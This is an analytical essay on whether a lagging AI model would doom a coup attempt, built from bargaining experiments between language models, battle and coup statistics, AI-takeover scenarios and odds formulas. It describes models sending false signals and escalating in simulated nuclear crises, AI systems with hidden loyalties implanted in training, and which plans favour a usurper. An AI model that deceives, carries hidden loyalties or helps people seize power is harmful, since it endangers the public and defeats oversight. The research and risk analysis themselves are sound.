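In bargaining, the size of the gain matters more than who wins. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle in pairs over cars, electronics and property. They told both agents the retail price, but told only the seller the wholesale cost and only the buyer its budget. The table compares the prices DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, reached against itself and against weaker models, on products that every pairing traded.

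| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Change in total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

A weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer did. These losses are shares of the price, and a seller has to cover its costs, so its profit falls by a larger percentage. If an item retails at $100 and costs $80 wholesale, DeepSeek-R1 would sell it to another copy of itself for about $94 and make $14. GPT-3.5 would get less than $83 and make under $3, so a 12% lower price would cut the profit by four-fifths. But GPT-3.5 was years behind the best models, so this was not a small gap.

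In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees in a week-long market. In two of four parallel versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same generation. The same item fetched $2.68 more when Opus sold it and cost $2.45 less when Opus bought it, advantages of 13% and 12% given an average price of about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

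Here the buyer's model mattered about as much as the seller's, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Instructions mattered less than in persuasion, since telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 was perfectly fair, fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who can't tell that they are getting poor terms have little reason to look for a better model.

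### Both sides can gain, and both can walk away

Zhu and colleagues describe the haggling they study as zero-sum. That is true of the price once the two sides are certain to agree, but not of bargaining as a whole, because a deal can leave both sides better off and neither gains anything if one walks away.

Suppose an item costs the seller $80 and is worth $100 to the buyer. A tough seller asks for $96 and closes the deal 60% of the time, while a softer one asks for $92 and closes it 90% of the time.

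| Seller | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tough | 60% × $16 = $9.60 | 60% × $4 = $2.40 |
| Softer | 90% × $12 = $10.80 | 90% × $8 = $7.20 |

Both sides do better with the softer seller. Similarly, among the nine models, OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but closed fewer deals than average, while GPT-4.1 made the largest total profit by balancing price against the risk of no deal. A win rate can't describe such results, which may partly explain why Bargaining had the narrowest spread of ratings in Game Arena.

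The right to refuse a deal should also limit what a weaker bargainer can lose, but only if the agent turns down bad deals. Zhu and colleagues told every buyer to reject prices above its budget, yet Qwen2.5-7B broke the limit in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyers revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the retail price. If a usurper let a weak model negotiate with potential allies, the model might promise more than the coup could deliver. A person who checked each offer before it went out could prevent most of that loss.

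## How well does superior strength predict who wins wars?

A party that dislikes an offer can walk away, but the other side may then use force. Centuries of records of battles and wars show how much advantages in numbers, quality and leadership have mattered in such conflicts, though most of these records predate modern AI.

### Lanchester's square law

In 1916, the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations for how two armies wear each other down. He assumed that every soldier can fire at any enemy soldier, so an army's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. Suppose armies X and Y have x and y soldiers, with effectiveness φ and κ per soldier. Then

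- X loses soldiers at the rate κy
- Y loses soldiers at the rate φx

*Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) explains that, under these equations, φx² and κy² both shrink at the rate 2φκxy during the battle, so the difference φx² − κy² never changes. X wins if the difference is positive at the start, and Y wins if it is negative. This is Lanchester's square law, in which a side's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers.

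Suppose each army has 1,000 soldiers and X's are 10% more effective (φ = 1.1 and κ = 1). The difference is 1.1 × 1,000² − 1,000² = 100,000. When Y has nobody left, 1.1x² must still equal 100,000, so X has about 300 survivors. A 10% edge in effectiveness is therefore enough to destroy the other army. Yet Y could have cancelled that edge with only 5% more soldiers, because 1.05² is about 1.1. In the Tullock formula, Y would need 10% more resources to do so.

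Lanchester also had a linear law for battles in which soldiers can't see their targets, as when guerrillas hide. An army's losses then also depend on its own size, since a bigger hidden force is easier to hit by chance. Under this law, φx − κy stays constant, and numbers and quality count equally. The table gives the winner's survivors under each law when the losing army starts with 1,000 soldiers.

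| Winner's advantage | Survivors, square law | Survivors, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more effective soldiers | 302 | 91 |
| 10% more soldiers | 458 | 100 |

Under the square law, an army also gains by fighting its enemy in pieces. If 1,000 soldiers fight 1,400 at once, they need to be almost twice as effective to have an even chance. But if they fight two groups of 700 one after the other, they can win while being only as effective as the enemy, with 714 left after the first fight and about 140 after the second. Catching an enemy before it has assembled can help far more than a 10% edge in quality.

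According to Hwang, studies by Engel in 1954 and Samz in 1972 confirmed the equations with combat data from the American capture of Iwo Jima from Japan in the Second World War. This is good evidence about how losses build up in one battle, but it doesn't show that the equations could have predicted the winner. That would have required knowing in advance how effective each side's soldiers would be.

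### Adding luck to the equations

Lanchester's equations don't include luck, so the side with the greater fighting strength always wins, even if it is ahead by a single soldier. This is equivalent to an infinite exponent in the Tullock formula. Hwang points out that the equations approximate a random process, and that the approximation is best for large, unevenly matched armies and worst when one side has only a small edge.

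We can add luck back to the model by letting casualties happen one at a time, each falling on one army or the other with probability proportional to the fire that army is taking. The table gives the approximate chance that an army whose soldiers are 10% more effective beats an army of the same initial size.

| Soldiers on each side | Better army's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 10 | 57% |
| 100 | 72% |
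| 1,000 | 97% |

The better side wins a skirmish between squads only slightly more often, but it wins a battle between thousands more reliably because the luck of individual shots averages out, as it does over a long series of games. For nearly equal armies of N soldiers, the random version of Lanchester's square law behaves roughly like a Tullock contest with an exponent of √N for quality and 2√N for numbers.

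Even this version probably overstates how decisive small advantages are, because it treats each casualty as an independent random event. In a real battle, fog, a lost order or a panic can affect thousands of soldiers at once.

### How decisive were real battles?

Hwang estimated the exponent from two sets of historical battles. The first contains 315 battles from seventeenth-century European wars, with the number of soldiers on each side. The second contains 188 observations from the Second World War and gives only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, an estimate of fighting strength rather than a headcount. He adjusted for which armies were fighting and, in the older battles, for which war it was. The win rates below are calculated from his exponents with the Tullock formula, assuming the sides are otherwise equal.

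| Battles | Exponent | Win rate with a 10% advantage | Win rate with twice the strength | Advantage needed to win 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeenth century (soldiers) | 0.70 | 52% | 62% | 23 times |
| Second World War (combat power) | 3.42 | 58% | 91% | 1.9 times |

The seventeenth-century armies averaged about 21,000 soldiers. For armies that size, the random version of Lanchester's law would give an exponent of about 290 for troop numbers, but Hwang's estimate is 0.70. Evidently, luck that affects whole armies at once and differences that a headcount misses mattered far more than the luck of individual shots.

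The two exponents are based on different measures of strength, so the gap between them may not mean that battles became more decisive over three centuries. When a measure leaves out something that matters, such as training, the effect of the missing factor looks like luck and lowers the exponent. A headcount leaves out more than an estimate of combat power does. Similarly, an index of AI capability that missed the skills a conflict depends on would make a real lead look less decisive.

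Hwang also tested whether the ratio between the armies or the difference between them better predicts the winner. The ratio was clearly the better predictor in the seventeenth-century battles, which fits Hirshleifer's expectation for open battlefields. In *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*, Hwang (2011) applied the same approach to how much states spend on arms and when they prefer to settle.

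*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) gives several good reasons to distrust any exponent estimated from battles. The Second World War data contain only ratios, so they can't be used to test the difference form. Strength is hard to measure. The sides also choose how much to commit during the battle. A winning commander may hold troops back and a losing one may give up, so forces and results affect each other.

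### Leadership, technology and hindsight

Much of the battle data comes from HERO, a project in which military historians recorded each side's size and rated qualities such as its leadership and morale. The Dupuy Institute describes a comparison of HERO's Second World War engagements with an older collection of battles. Force ratios did not predict success well in either set.

Rotte and Schmidt (2002) used the HERO data to estimate what helps an attacker. The table shows some of their results, as reproduced by Jia and Skaperdas. The figure for force ratio is for a one-unit increase, such as from 2:1 to 3:1. The others are for a one-step advantage in the quality named.

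| Attacker's advantage | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Leadership | +45 |
| Morale | +27 |
| Intelligence | +26 |
| Logistics | +20 |
| Surprise | +14 |
| Force ratio | +5 |
| Training | −2 |
| Technology | −6 |

The last two effects are too small to distinguish from zero. The technology result looks discouraging for anyone who expects a better AI model to win wars, but its margin of error runs from a loss of about 29 points to a gain of about 17, so a useful advantage is still possible. AI might also help through intelligence or logistics, where the estimated effects are large.

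The leadership figure deserves more suspicion because the historians knew who had won when they rated the generals, and winning tends to make a general look good. Reiter and Stam (1998) argued that this bias can't be severe, because a severe bias would have produced much stronger correlations between the ratings and the results than they found. Even so, a rating made after the battle may not reflect what anyone could have known before it.

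The political scientist Stephen Biddle gives even less weight to numbers. In *Military Power* (2004), as Hwang summarises it, he argues that the results of modern wars depend largely on "force employment", meaning the doctrine and tactics an army uses, and that superior numbers can be almost irrelevant. Here too, it is much easier to recognise good force employment after an army has won than to measure it in advance.

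Skill in battle doesn't always decide the war, either. Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel, compared 81 engagements between Allied and German forces in 1943 and 1944. He concluded that the Germans consistently fought more efficiently, even though they lost the war.

If Biddle is right, a usurper with a lagging model should worry less about the model's quality than about how well people use it. Likewise, a frontier model may add little to a defending government's strength if its officers don't trust it or haven't practised with it.

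### Why the usual measure of power predicts so little

Political scientists usually measure relative strength with the capability ratio, one state's share of the two states' combined resources, such as troops, military spending and industrial output. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes between states end.

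A new measure, built with machine learning from the same data as the capability ratio, predicted the outcomes about ten times better. Substituting it for the ratio in 18 earlier analyses usually improved the fit. So the data did contain information about who would prevail, most of which the simple ratio discarded. Because the ratio predicted almost nothing, though, the new measure's predictive power may still be modest. If the ratio avoided 1% of the mistakes that guessing makes, the new measure would avoid about 10%.

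A deeper problem with every study of this kind is that states choose which wars to fight. Hwang summarises James Fearon's 1995 argument that war wastes resources, so rational leaders should prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. They may fail to reach one because each side has private information about its own army or its willingness to fight, or because neither can trust the other to keep a promise. When one side is obviously stronger, a settlement should be easier to reach, and many of the most lopsided wars never happen.

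Battle records can badly distort how much army size matters if outnumbered armies avoid battles they would probably lose. Suppose half of all outnumbered armies have a hidden strength and would win 60% of their battles, while the other half would win 10%. If they all fought, outnumbered armies would win 35% of the time. But if those without the hidden strength retreat or surrender, the rest win 60%, and a historian who knew only the headcounts would wrongly conclude that being outnumbered helps.

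The real distortion is surely smaller, but it probably runs in the same direction, so the exponents estimated from battles are more likely to be too low than too high.

### When the strong lose

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) looked at wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger. He measured power by multiplying a country's armed forces by its population, then halved the result for the stronger side, since strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. He included a war if the remaining advantage was at least 5 to 1. This threshold is lower than it sounds, because a country reaches it with a little over three times its opponent's population and a similar advantage in soldiers.

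The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars. If all of them had been exactly at the 5-to-1 threshold, this would imply a Tullock exponent of about 0.5. Many of the gaps were larger, so the true exponent for this measure of power must be lower.

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces. An indirect one tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight, for example through guerrilla warfare or, on the stronger side, attacks on civilians. If both sides take the same approach, the weaker one has no protection from the other's power. If they take opposite approaches, the war drags on and the stronger side tends to lose patience.

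| Strategies | Stronger side won | Weaker side won | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 76% | 24% | 2.7 years |
| Opposite approaches | 37% | 63% | 4.9 years |

In the Murid War of 1830 to 1859, Russia fought the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus, who attacked Russian columns and then vanished into the beech forests of Chechnya. Russia eventually cut down enough trees to bring heavy artillery up to the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed. In Lanchester's terms, the forest had kept the larger army from concentrating its fire, and clearing the trees restored the advantage of numbers.

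The weaker side has also won more often over time. The second column below comes from the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), which summarizes Arreguín-Toft's later book, and the third comes from his article.

| Period | Weaker side won | Wars with opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 12% | 6% |
| 1850–1899 | 21% | 10% |
| 1900–1949 | 35% | 16% |
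| 1950–1999 | 51% | 22% |

The growing share of wars with opposite approaches, which is Arreguín-Toft's explanation for the trend, accounts for only a small part of it. If the weaker side had always won 24% of wars with the same approach and 63% of the others, the change in the mix of wars would have raised its overall win rate from 26% to 33%. The actual rise was from 12% to 51%. He mentions two rival explanations, the spread of modern small arms and the rise of nationalism. His coding may also contribute, because he counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, and wars still unfinished in 1998 can only raise the 51% figure.

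The finding about strategies is based on few cases. His percentages imply that the two sides used opposite approaches in only about 22 wars, and the weaker side won about 14 of them. It also isn't clear that strategy came first, since a weak army that can hold out for years has more chance to become a guerrilla force.

In most of these wars a strong state attacked a weaker one, and the weaker one counted as the winner if the attacker gave up. Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big nations lose small wars because their own survival isn't at stake, so the public or rival elites eventually force them to stop. Arreguín-Toft thinks this is true of some wars, but that strong states often become very determined once they are fighting. Either way, a government defending its own capital has nowhere to withdraw to, so the 30% can't be used as a usurper's odds of winning a coup.

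### Frontier models in simulated nuclear crises

None of these wars had AIs making the decisions on both sides. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself.

On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each also announced what it intended to do, but the announcement could be false. Occasionally a simulated accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident. Some scenarios had a fixed deadline. The table gives each model's wins and losses against the other two.

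| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Claude Sonnet 4 came out about seven months before the other two models, which is similar to the lag between open-weight models and the frontier. It would probably have come last if general ability had decided these games. Instead, it had the best record, although 12 games are far too few to be sure of the ranking. A player with a 50% chance of winning each game would do at least as well about one time in five.

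Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 in scenarios without a deadline and lost all three in scenarios with one. If every game were a coin toss, a complete reversal like this would happen about 3% of the time. Payne warns that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

The models' reasoning suggests how time pressure could have such an effect. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 announced restraint and usually kept to it, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it often held back until it was about to lose and then escalated sharply. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

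Claude's usual way of judging opponents worked well in the open-ended games but failed when the opponent's behaviour changed. A usurper who had studied the defenders' model in ordinary conditions might misjudge it in the same way, because a coup would put the model under pressures the usurper had never seen it face.

Payne's win rates also count some results as victories that no sane leader would want. In two of GPT-5.2's wins, an accident turned its less extreme final move into an all-out nuclear attack. No model made even a minimal concession in any of the 21 games. Human leaders sometimes do, and a settlement can leave the weaker side with much more than it would keep if it fought on and lost.

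## Would a slightly weaker model cost a usurper the struggle?

Plotters who lose a coup can expect prison, exile or execution, and rarely a settlement. About half of recorded coup attempts succeed, and that rate is the best starting point for estimating a usurper's chances, before asking how much a gap between two AI models would change them.

### How often coups succeed

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced a list of coup attempts that Powell and Thyne still update. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting leader, which excludes popular uprisings and foreign invasions. An attempt succeeds if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes* counts 491 attempts on the list, of which 245 succeeded, and *Leadership Transitions and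 Survival* dates those successes to 1950–2024.

Other researchers get different rates. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has a longer list that also includes conspiracies, meaning plots that never became open attempts. Pew Research Center's *Despite apparent coup in Zimbabwe, armed takeovers have become less common worldwide* reports a third count, from the Center for Systemic Peace.

| List | Period | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
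|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2024 | 245 | 246 | 50% |
| Cline Center, open attempts only | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 408 | 54% |
| Cline Center, with conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 472 | 689 | 41% |
| Center for Systemic Peace | 1945–2017 | 225 | 328 | 41% |

The rate that includes conspiracies is more relevant to a usurper who is still planning. Even 41% is probably too high, because no list includes plots that fizzled out unnoticed.

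Powell and Thyne's latest update, on 29 August 2026, added an attempt in Niger that same day, and they warn that substantial revisions will follow. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling junta across the capital for several hours before the defence ministry claimed to have regained control. ADF Magazine reports that in late 2025 soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar and tried but failed to do so in Benin. Adding these four cases leaves the success rate at one half.

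An officer picked at random would not have an even chance of taking over the country, because plotters choose their moment. Suppose that winning is worth V to a plotter and losing costs C. With a probability p of success, an attempt is worthwhile if pV is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that

p > C / (V + C)

A plotter who fears defeat as much as he wants victory should therefore wait until his chances reach 50%. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that this is why the success rate is near one half, and that the rate depends on plotters' attitude to risk rather than the strength of the governments they attack, because plotters move as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging.

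The argument explains the average success rate better than the differences between countries. *Coups and regimes* lists 13 attempts in Haiti, 9 of them successful, and 13 in Venezuela, all of which failed. If every attempt had an even chance, the probability of 13 failures in a row would be about 1 in 8,200. An extreme run is more likely to turn up somewhere when there are many countries, but luck is still a poor explanation for Venezuela's. Venezuelan plotters may have wanted power badly enough to accept long odds, which is consistent with Capozza's argument, or they may have misjudged their chances.

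### Forecasting coups and forecasting winners

Statistical models are fairly good at identifying countries at risk of a coup. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017) tested several on the years 2007 to 2016. Given one case with a successful coup and one without, the models gave the higher risk to the case with the coup 73% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For failed attempts, the range was 79% to 84%. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024) reports that their model for the International Monetary Fund gave a high probability to most of the coups of 2020 to 2023.

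Predicting who will win once an attempt has begun is a different problem. Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017* gives separate probabilities of a successful and a failed attempt for each country, from which we can in principle calculate an attempt's chance of success. If a country had a 2% risk of a successful coup and a 3% risk of a failed one, an attempt there would have a 40% chance of succeeding. But Predictive Heuristics scored its forecasts of success and failure separately, so we can't tell how accurate this calculation would be.

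The leader's fate does seem to matter. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) studied coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 and found that those in which plotters captured the leader were more likely to succeed. His findings also suggest that a separate presidential guard makes capture less likely. Some of the link between capture and success may run the other way, since plotters who are already winning can more easily catch a president.

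The coup attempt in Benin in December 2025 shows how few people may be involved. According to The Standard's *Africa coups*, a group of soldiers announced that they had removed President Patrice Talon, while his entourage said he was safe and the army was regaining control. The attempt failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened. It might have succeeded if Talon's guards had handed him over or Nigeria's leaders had waited a day.

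A soldier who backs the losing side may be purged or shot, so each soldier tries to guess which side the others will join. If enough of them expect the coup to succeed, they will obey the plotters and it will succeed. That is why plotters hurry to declare victory before they have won.

It isn't obvious how a slightly better AI model would affect a usurper's struggle for power. People who expect it to matter a great deal usually think AI will change how such struggles work.

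### If AI speeds up AI research

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a race between an American and a Chinese AI developer. By August 2027 in the story, the Chinese are two months behind, and their leaders conclude that "small differences in AI capabilities today mean critical gaps in military capability tomorrow", because AI now does much of the research. It makes algorithmic progress 25 times as fast as normal in America and 10 times as fast in China, so each calendar month adds 15 months of normal algorithmic progress to the American lead. Computing power, which accounts for about half of ordinary progress in the scenario, still grows at its normal pace, so the overall lead would grow by about seven and a half months of normal progress per calendar month.

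Faster AI progress would hurt even a usurper who has downloaded or stolen a model and isn't in a research race, because the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in capability. At the recent pace, a model six months behind is about 7 points behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If progress became five times as fast, a six-month lag would be about 35 points, far more than the 20 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

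This argument seems right, but it is about small gaps becoming large ones. It doesn't show that a small gap decides anything, and it gives plotters a reason to move early, before the gap has grown. The numbers are also invented for a story whose pace, by its own estimate, could be up to five times slower or faster. Even in the story, a lead doesn't always win. The American president orders cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, but they do no serious immediate damage because the Chinese have disconnected their main data centre from outside networks.

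Theft looks less promising in the scenario. Chinese spies steal an American model in February 2027, but six months later China's developer is working at half the American pace, mainly for lack of computing power. A faction that stole a frontier model would face a much worse shortage, since it would have fewer chips than China, and it could run far fewer copies of the model than the defenders could.

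Rapid progress could also give the usurper the stronger model. The AI 2027 website's summary warns that anyone with total control over superintelligent AI could seize total power, and in the story a small committee oversees the project that builds it. If the plotters sat on that committee, the rest of the government would have the weaker model.

### If machines replace soldiers

Much of the uncertainty about whether a coup will succeed comes from people who might refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this obstacle. Anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but a leader with enough AI systems and military robots could do without most of them. If machines did the fighting and the administration, the quality of each side's AI could matter much more to the outcome.

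It's less clear that a small difference in quality would matter. The dangers that Davidson and colleagues emphasise are AI systems built to be loyal to a particular leader, hidden loyalties inserted during training, and exclusive access to very capable models. The first two depend on who controls the AI systems. If an army's robots obey whoever holds certain credentials, the side with those credentials controls the army, even if the other side's model is a year ahead. Exclusive access does involve a gap in ability, but one side would have a capability that the other lacks, rather than a slightly better version of the same capability.

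Automation might even make the outcome more random. Ten thousand soldiers decide more or less separately, though they watch one another, whereas a trick that fools every copy of a model could turn a whole force at once. That added randomness would favor a usurper whose model is weaker than the defenders'.

So automation probably makes the outcome depend less on human loyalty and partly more on passwords, access rights and hidden flaws. How much the model's quality matters would depend on how the state had arranged its systems. The argument is also weak where people still guard the palace and the television station.

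### Many rounds, or one night

A tiny edge in each exchange can become a near-certain win over a long enough series. AI agents could fit thousands of exchanges into a night, so a slightly better model might defeat a slightly worse one while the generals are still asleep.

A slightly weaker model would cost a usurper the struggle only if the exchanges added up to control of the state. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, examines the proposition that cyber conflict moves at network speed tactically but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. He also notes that cyberattacks played a somewhat limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which lends some support to the view that attackers gain less from them than once believed. A side could win nearly every exchange on a ministry's network and still lose the capital if military officers took their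 orders by radio or from someone they knew.

The open part of a coup also tends to be short, and in Niger it took hours. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) also emphasizes the early hours in its advice to American officials on how to respond. If one decision by one garrison settles the matter, a small capability edge does not build into a large advantage.

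The months before the attempt are different because defenders can search for a plot every day. Suppose a government's monitoring has a 1% chance each week of uncovering a conspiracy that takes 26 weeks to prepare. It will catch 1 − 0.99²⁶, or 23%, of such plots. If a better model raises the weekly chance to 1.5%, it will catch 32%. This stage is important because conspiracies make up 281 of the 1,161 events on the Cline Center's list. The plotters' own model could help them hide, but neither side's model would help much if the plotters kept their dealings off computers altogether.

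A small lead therefore seems more likely to matter during surveillance and infiltration than on the night of the coup. The better model helps a government that is already looking for plots, but not one that trusts its officers or whose surveillance chief is among the plotters.

### Tasks that need only a good enough model

Plotters need to draft orders, work out which units are near the capital, translate intercepted messages and keep to a timetable. A weaker model may already do tasks like these about as well as they can be done.

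*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds the idea into a model of how AI capabilities spread. The important variable is when each side first obtains an adequate substitute for a given capability. A system that is adequate for one task may fail at the next, and Commey gives the example of a model that can find software flaws but can't carry out an intrusion by itself, reconstruct an incident or deploy a repair. Whether a weaker model hinders a usurper therefore depends on which steps of the plan it can't do. If it can do them all, being six months behind is no disadvantage on those steps.

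Whether a model is good enough can depend on the opponent. Any recent video model might produce a fake presidential resignation that fools soldiers who see it on their phones at three in the morning. The defenders' better model might expose the fake within minutes, but those soldiers would still have to see the correction and believe it. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that perceptions can drive outcomes in a coup and that AI strengthens false information. The president could reply most convincingly by appearing in public, and he only needs to be free to do that.

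A lagging model is probably inadequate only for tasks in which a frontier model is working against it, as in CyberArena's live matches. The capability gap matters much more for a plan that depends on breaking into well-defended systems than for one that depends on a colonel and a forged order. The usurper can avoid much of the disadvantage by choosing the second kind of plan.

### Access, numbers and local knowledge

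Lohn observes that insiders can do great damage with little technical skill because of their access, and coup plotters are insiders by definition. An officer with a valid password, for example, doesn't have to break in. Similarly, in Capozza's model, weight in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity, so a large crowd adds nothing, and success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower.

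*AI 2027 Thoughts*, a reply to the scenario, also considers older examples, such as Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs. It finds little evidence that differences in intelligence mattered most and suggests that accumulated knowledge probably counted for more. The examples are too loose to prove much, and the reply warns against trusting the intuition that a three-month lead is small. But knowledge of which commander resents the president is also accumulated, and no frontier model has it unless someone provides it.

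Governments also have access and local knowledge, which weakens this argument. Lohn collected nine reasons why attackers should have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine why defenders should. Attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while bureaucracy slows defenders. But attackers must also get through every layer of defense, and defenders can observe their own networks and lay them out as they like. Lohn concludes that no single answer covers the whole field and calls his assessments preliminary. So position can outweigh a small gap in model quality, but it may favor either the usurper or the government.

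Sheer volume is more likely to favour the government, which can usually afford to run more copies of any model than a faction can.

### A frontier model that nobody has installed

Defenders benefit only from the model they use. In *AI 2027*, the US Defense Department starts to expand its AI contracts in 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the work. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of some months between the United States and China is effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

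Simple addition shows how a lead can reverse. The model that a side is using is behind the frontier by

the lag of the best model it can get + the time it takes to put that model to work

Suppose a usurper can get a model six months behind the frontier and needs a month to get it running. Suppose also that the government can buy the best model on the day of its release but needs 18 months to approve it, connect it to its systems and train people to use it. Once both models are in use, the usurper's is seven months behind the frontier and the government's is 18 months behind, so the usurper is 11 months ahead.

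Commey reaches the same point through probability. If selected defenders get a model first, they have a head start only if they deploy it before the adversary obtains an adequate substitute and before its public release. Suppose that no release is planned, and that each side's waiting time is random with a constant chance of ending in any given week. The defenders deploy in time with probability

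μ / (μ + λ)

where μ is the defenders' average rate of deployment and λ is the adversary's average rate of acquisition. If deployment takes 12 months on average and acquisition takes 6, the defenders have a real head start only one time in three. These are illustrative inputs, as are Commey's own, which imply that a sophisticated adversary would need about a year.

Slow adoption doesn't always favour the usurper. If the plotters are army officers, the procurement rules that slow the government also apply to the units they command, and an unofficial AI system inside a barracks might attract attention. A small group should usually adopt AI faster, though, because it needs only a few laptops and some rented servers. In a crisis the government, unlike the usurper, could ask a frontier developer to put its best model and engineers to work that day. They might find flaws and repair servers quickly,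 but they would not know the ministry's systems, and its staff would not have practised with them.

This seems the most practical reason to doubt that a small lead would protect a government. It depends on a delay that officials can measure and shorten, and it applies even to tasks where the better model would win easily.

### An illustration with invented numbers

We can combine skill and chance in a single formula. Let s be the share of struggles that a contest of skill settles, w the defenders' chance of winning that contest, and c their chance of winning when something else settles the matter. The defenders' overall chance is

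s × w + (1 − s) × c

Take w = 76%, the expected score for a lead of 200 Elo points. That is close to the rough estimate for the best-scoring frontier model against a leading open-weight one in CyberArena. Take c = 50%. If skill settles 30% of struggles, the defenders win

0.3 × 76% + 0.7 × 50% ≈ 58%

If skill settles 90% of struggles, the side with the better model wins about 73% of them. With equally good models, each side would win 50% in both cases, so the same lead adds about 23 percentage points here, compared with about 8 in the first case.

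Changing c changes the defenders' chance of winning with equal models, but not how much the better model adds to it. If a loyal army gave the defenders an 80% chance whenever skill didn't settle the matter, then with s at 30% they would win 71% of struggles with equal models. With the better model they would win 79%, which is still a gain of 8 points.

An unequal starting position within the contest of skill has a different effect, because the odds from position and the odds from the better model multiply. The defenders' 76% chance with the better model is equivalent to odds of about 3.2 to 1. If the usurper is an insider whose access would give odds of 4 to 1 against defenders with an equally good model, the defenders' better model changes their odds to 3.2 to 4, or a 44% chance. The table shows the defenders' overall chance for three starting positions, with c at 50%.

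| Position in the contest of skill | Skill settles 30%, equal models | Skill settles 30%, defenders' model better | Skill settles 90%, equal models | Skill settles 90%, defenders' model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 for the usurper | 41% | 48% | 23% | 45% |
| Even | 50% | 58% | 50% | 73% |
| 4 to 1 for the defenders | 59% | 63% | 77% | 88% |

A better model helps defenders about half as much when they already hold the stronger position as when they start level, because they would win most of those contests anyway. It is unclear which row applies to a coup, which could involve both ground fighting and cyber conflict. Lohn mentions the old rule of thumb that a ground invasion needs three times as many troops as the defence, and the common belief that the attacker has the advantage in cyber conflict.

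The formula also assumes that either skill or something else settles each struggle. A usurper may need to win twice, for example by disabling the government's communications and winning over the army. If each has an even chance when the models are equal, the plan works 25% of the time. If the worse model cuts the chance of the technical part to 24%, the plan works 12% of the time, so the lag halves the usurper's chances even though the chance of winning over the army hasn't changed. If either success alone would be enough, the usurper's chance falls only from 75% to 62%. This suggests that a usurper with a lagging model would do better with a plan that can succeed without the technical part.

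Plotters who can work this out may wait. If they move only when their chances reach 50%, as in the simplest case of Capozza's argument, then a better defending model makes them wait until a scandal or a mutinous regiment has restored their chances, and some will never act. The success rate of attempted coups stays the same, but the government would face fewer of them. The model would deter plotters only if they knew how good it was and believed it was in use, though a secret model might still help the government win the struggle.

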